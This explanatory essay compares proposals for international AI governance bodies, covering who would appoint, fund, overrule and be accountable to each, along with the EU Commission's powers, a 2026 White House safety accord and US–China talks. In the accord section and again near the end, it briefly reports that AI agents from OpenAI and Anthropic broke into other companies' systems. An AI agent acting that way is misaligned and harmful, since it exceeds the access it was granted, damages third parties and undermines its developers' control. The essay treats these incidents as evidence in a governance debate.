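Scholars have proposed international agencies for artificial intelligence since at least 2018, but most of their plans, like Brownsword's, are vague about who would control the agency. The most detailed plan gives control to the American and Chinese governments. Of the bodies that exist at the end of 2026, the European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI companies and the clearest duties towards them. The United States relies on a voluntary agreement, and the officials who deal with the companies report to the president.

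### A forum that might gain powers later

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith revised their 2018 plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They expected that binding rules and strong enforcement would eventually be needed, because breaches would be hard to detect and one country's policies would affect the rest. But they thought that governments would be slow to share secrets or give up decisions about weapons, and that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write lasting rules. They concluded that the organisation should start informally in a neutral country and issue only recommendations, guidelines and standards.

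The agency's proposers left most of its constitution to politicians and later researchers, but insisted that it reflect the interests of everyone involved in AI and the existing balance of power. They wanted companies to take part because regulators usually lack the expertise to act alone.

Giving companies a say in the forum is sensible while its advice is not binding. It would be riskier if the forum later gained binding powers, because the companies would already have a say in how it used them.

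Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed a stronger body in *We, the Robots?* (2021). His agency would follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, promoting useful AI while policing a few prohibitions, such as one on systems that people cannot control or contain. If it copied the nuclear agency's statute, it would also answer to a board of governments. Its inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because anyone can copy a finished AI model in minutes without leaving the kind of traces that nuclear material leaves in soil. The specialised chips used to train models are easier to track, and later proposals rely on them.

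### Separate bodies for separate jobs

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science of the most advanced systems, much as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance.
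- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would widen access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models they need for safety work.

This division allows separate bodies to set safety rules and spread the technology. But Ho and colleagues also suggest offering the Collaborative's technology to countries that accept stricter rules. That would give governments a reason to join, but it would also give the people running the Collaborative a reason to overlook breaches by countries they wanted to keep as partners.

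Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the Commission's experts and politicians. They note that the IPCC's latest assessment drew on about 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI is scarce. A government that wants to distort a climate report has to argue against a large body of published evidence, but the Commission's experts would have much less to cite. The Commission's independence would therefore depend more on who chose its members, and governments would nominate them if it followed the IPCC's example.

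The paper doesn't settle whether governments alone would run the Governance Organization or share it with companies and other groups. It also leaves open whether a few leading countries should start it or membership should be broad from the beginning. A small group could act faster, but might find it harder to persuade other countries to join later.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. The organisation would check whether a country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

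A country that failed to impose these trade restrictions could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore be the default, since governments would have to cooperate to avoid it rather than to start it. But Trager and colleagues admit that if a major market left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

If a national regulator refused a company a licence to train a large model, the company could challenge the decision in that country's courts. Those courts usually could not hear a case against an international steward. Relying on national regulators works less well in countries whose courts are weak or obey the government.

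Much also depends on what certifiers test. Japan's nuclear regulator looked independent on paper before Fukushima, and a certifier who read only the statute might have approved it. Trager and colleagues suggest assessing whether a country's system achieves defined results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for controls on money laundering. This is a better test, although prevention is hard to measure.

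The organisation's structure is mostly undecided. It could belong to the United Nations, be an independent non-profit body, or be a partnership between governments and private groups. Trager and colleagues want board seats for technical experts, civil society, and countries both with and without leading AI companies. Staff could serve limited terms, with quotas for each region.

### A treaty controlled by two governments

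Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further and drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop governments and companies from building such AI until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

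The main limits apply to training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum, so the ban would cover many models like those that companies already sell. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to operate in a monitored facility.

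A technical body under a director-general would run the system, and an Executive Council would control it. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China. The council would appoint the director-general for four years, renewable once, and could recall him or her. It would also set the budget, which its members would fund.

The council would decide by consensus, which would have mixed effects on independence. The United States could not dismiss the director-general without China's agreement, so the director-general would have more protection than Bustani had in 2002. But either government could block a second term, so a director-general who wanted one would have to avoid offending both. If the two countries shared the cost equally, either could halve the budget by withholding its payment, whereas the United States frightened other members of the chemical weapons organisation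 by threatening to withhold less than a quarter of that organisation's budget.

Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions. The council approves "challenge inspections", which let inspectors visit a suspicious site. If the consensus rule applied to these approvals, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

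Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to keep gathering their own intelligence and checking on each other, rather than rely only on the technical body. This might well reassure both governments, but smaller countries without spy satellites would have to trust what they were told.

Countries outside the council would have to follow the rules without voting on them, though the council could invite some to its discussions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not even be a formal party. Scher and colleagues hope it would accept inspections anyway, as it does for its nuclear facilities. They argue that the arrangement reflects geopolitical reality, and they are probably right that neither power would join a body that could outvote it.

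Individual researchers would have less protection still. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Unlike the laboratory in the ferret case, a university team that exceeded them by mistake might therefore have to prove its innocence. Neither of the coalition's two organs is a court that could hear its case.

### The proposals side by side

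In the table, "open" means that the plan for the body's constitution does not settle the matter. Chesterman's row is based on the assumption that his agency would copy the nuclear agency's statute.

| Proposal | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can overrule | What it would publish | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | Open | Open | Governments can ignore its advice | Guidelines and standards | Open |
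| Chesterman | The board, with the member states' approval | Member states | The board | An annual report, with inspection findings going mainly to the board | States, in disputes over the statute |
| Ho and colleagues' Commission | Governments might nominate experts | Open | Open | Scientific assessments | Open |
| Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization | Open | Open | Open | Safety standards | Open |
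| Trager and colleagues | A mixed board could elect staff | Open | The board, in general | Standards and a list of certified countries | Companies, in national courts |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | United States and China | Either of them | Open | States, through a dispute process |

The gaps in the table reflect a weakness in the whole field. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, left for future research what main decisions an international AI institution would make and how it would make them. It also left open how to balance worldwide representation against the interests of the leading AI countries. Scher and colleagues' treaty settles that question almost entirely in favour of the leading countries.

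### Who knows enough to regulate?

Ho and colleagues worry that an AI Safety Project might not get enough access to companies' models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. A regulator would have the same difficulty because it needs experts who understand the newest models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate.

The companies have even helped design the agencies that might regulate them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its co-authors, and two of Trager's co-authors worked for Microsoft. This shows how hard it would be to create an expert AI regulator without the industry's help. It does not make the proposals wrong, and many of the co-authors are academics.

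Giving a regulator full access would also create a security risk, because a spy or careless employee there could leak how a company trained its best model. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspections of each leading company to its home government. This protects secrets but makes an international body dependent on the government that may have the most to gain from the company's success.

An evaluator's access to a company is more secure when the law guarantees it. A company can withdraw voluntary access as soon as the evaluator becomes inconvenient, and an evaluator who knows this may avoid awkward questions. A company cannot choose to keep out a regulator with a legal right of access, though the regulator still needs experts who can understand what they find.

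### Rules that go out of date

AI also changes faster than governments usually make rules. Ho and colleagues observe that a model among the most advanced a year ago may already be outdated and widely available. They suggest that a standard-setting body work with smaller groups of experts who can move faster. But this would give more influence to people chosen by fewer governments.

A numerical limit can weaken even if nobody changes it. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After three years, a developer within Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ could build a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The limit would have to fall by two thirds every year to keep the same abilities out of reach.

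Scher and colleagues would let the director-general tighten the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This arrangement resembles a steward's emergency powers.

Either council member can block the approval. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of vetoing a necessary change, and they decide independently, a council of two would block it 19 per cent of the time and a council of five 41 per cent. After a deadlock, the old limit returns and becomes less effective as methods improve. A schedule that lowered the limit every year unless the members agreed to stop would be safer, but it would do more harm if progress slowed, because it would ban harmless work.

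Trager and colleagues use the same figure, 10²⁴ calculations, as an example of where a licence might become necessary, and they expect to adjust it. The European Union presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and imposes extra safety duties. One plan therefore licenses training that another would prohibit. To justify either rule, a regulator would need to explain what becomes dangerous at the threshold, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows.

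### The UN panel and the European Commission

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

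The panel resembles Ho and colleagues' Commission, but it is more independent of governments than the IPCC because they don't have to approve its annual report line by line. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel cannot make companies disclose anything. A separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets governments and others discuss the findings. Neither body has an appeals process, but this does little harm because neither restricts anyone's conduct.

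The European Commission's powers are much stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

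The Commission must let a company respond before fining it, and the company can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine. A citizen who thinks the Commission is too lenient will find it much harder to sue, because EU law usually requires a direct and individual interest in the matter. A panel of independent scientists partly makes up for this difficulty, since it can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. But the Commission selects the panel and decides what to do about its warnings.

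EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Commission's main conflict of interest is that the office enforcing the AI rules sits in a department that also promotes Europe's AI industry. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar arrangement before Fukushima. The conflict may be milder at present because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. But this exposes the Commission to foreign pressure, since President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

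The Commission is therefore the existing body closest to a steward for AI, although it protects one region and its mandate includes economic growth. A company could also keep a dangerous model out of Europe and continue to develop it elsewhere.

### The White House accord and its overseer

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a safety accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors and try to ensure their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems.

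The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They would catch an agent that attacked another company against its developers' wishes, but not a system that was dangerous by design, because the standard is the company's own intentions. Auditors would have some independence in choosing how to test a system, but they could not decide what counts as safe.

The accord appears to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* explains. On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. The announcement set no timeline and did not specify the task force's authority, and nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Trump had also ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders had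 asked for it.

The task force's other named leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can dismiss even the trade commission's chairman at will. The task force is therefore accountable to an elected politician but has almost no independence from him. Its main job is to keep America ahead in AI, so any member who wanted to slow a company down for safety would be working against that goal.

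Clayton has pointed to finance as an example of regulators working out risk models together with industry in America, but it is a less encouraging example than it sounds. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest investment banks under a voluntary programme that let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Bear Stearns had to be rescued in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers failed in September. The commission's chairman then ended the programme and concluded that voluntary regulation does not work.

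### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific promise in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see a model before its release and talk to the people building it, so they would probably learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year.

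Evaluators invited by a company would have better access than the UN panel but weaker protection than a public inspector, because the company can also ask them to leave. A contract could reduce this danger by guaranteeing their funding for several years and letting them warn the government without the company's permission, but the company would still have chosen them.

Evaluators who work inside a company are also at greater risk of capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at the same plant. AI companies could rotate their evaluators too, although few people may have the skills to replace them.

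Who controls the evaluators' reports matters as much as what the evaluators can access. If a company can edit a report or keep it secret, the public has to take the company's word that the evaluators found nothing serious. An outside reviewer could check what the company removed, as one could with dangerous evidence in a steward's decisions.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The same two governments would control Scher and colleagues' treaty, but the dialogue is ordinary diplomacy. It has no independent head who could report a breach, and either side can stop attending.

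An incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But each government would decide what to disclose, and people in other countries would have no right to know what either had admitted.

### The case against a global regulator

Some critics think the world is better off without a powerful AI agency. Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that control by a global regulatory authority is "both unwise and unlikely to work". He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets.

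He thinks it would not work because many countries will never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries are developing them. He also considers it unwise because people learn to make technology safer by trying it and correcting their mistakes. A regulator that demanded proof of safety in advance would slow this learning and could block inventions that reduce other dangers. Strict global control might also restrict freedom or increase hostility between countries, creating worse risks than it removed.

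Thierer prefers constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies. He would rely heavily on "soft law", meaning informal agreements and standards that are not legally binding. He accepts that a few uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition, may need more caution.

His political prediction has been fairly accurate so far. No global AI regulator exists in 2026, and the American government has refused to regulate AI even at home. But his objection applies much more to Scher and colleagues' treaty than to some of the other plans. He cites Erdélyi and Goldsmith as an example of the demand for a global regulator, although the organisation they propose would begin with the kind of non-binding standards he recommends. Trager and colleagues' system could start with a few willing countries and use access to their markets to attract others.

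His argument about learning is good when mistakes are small enough to correct. The agents that broke into other companies' systems did limited damage, and the incidents helped persuade the heads of leading AI companies that development should slow down. Trial and error works much worse when one mistake could kill millions of people. A regulator can allow for this by leaving most uses of AI alone and requiring permission only where the possible damage is catastrophic.

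Thierer's point about adversaries is the hardest to answer. A country that stopped alone might only lose its lead, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They conclude that any halt must be worldwide and verifiable by inspectors. Thierer would reply that governments will not accept such inspections. Both could be right, in which case governments would reject the agreement that a halt requires.

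The White House accord is a fair test of his alternative, soft law, because it is voluntary and flexible and depends on companies and outside experts. Soft law will have worked if an auditor finds a dangerous system and the company delays its release, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company that releases the system anyway.
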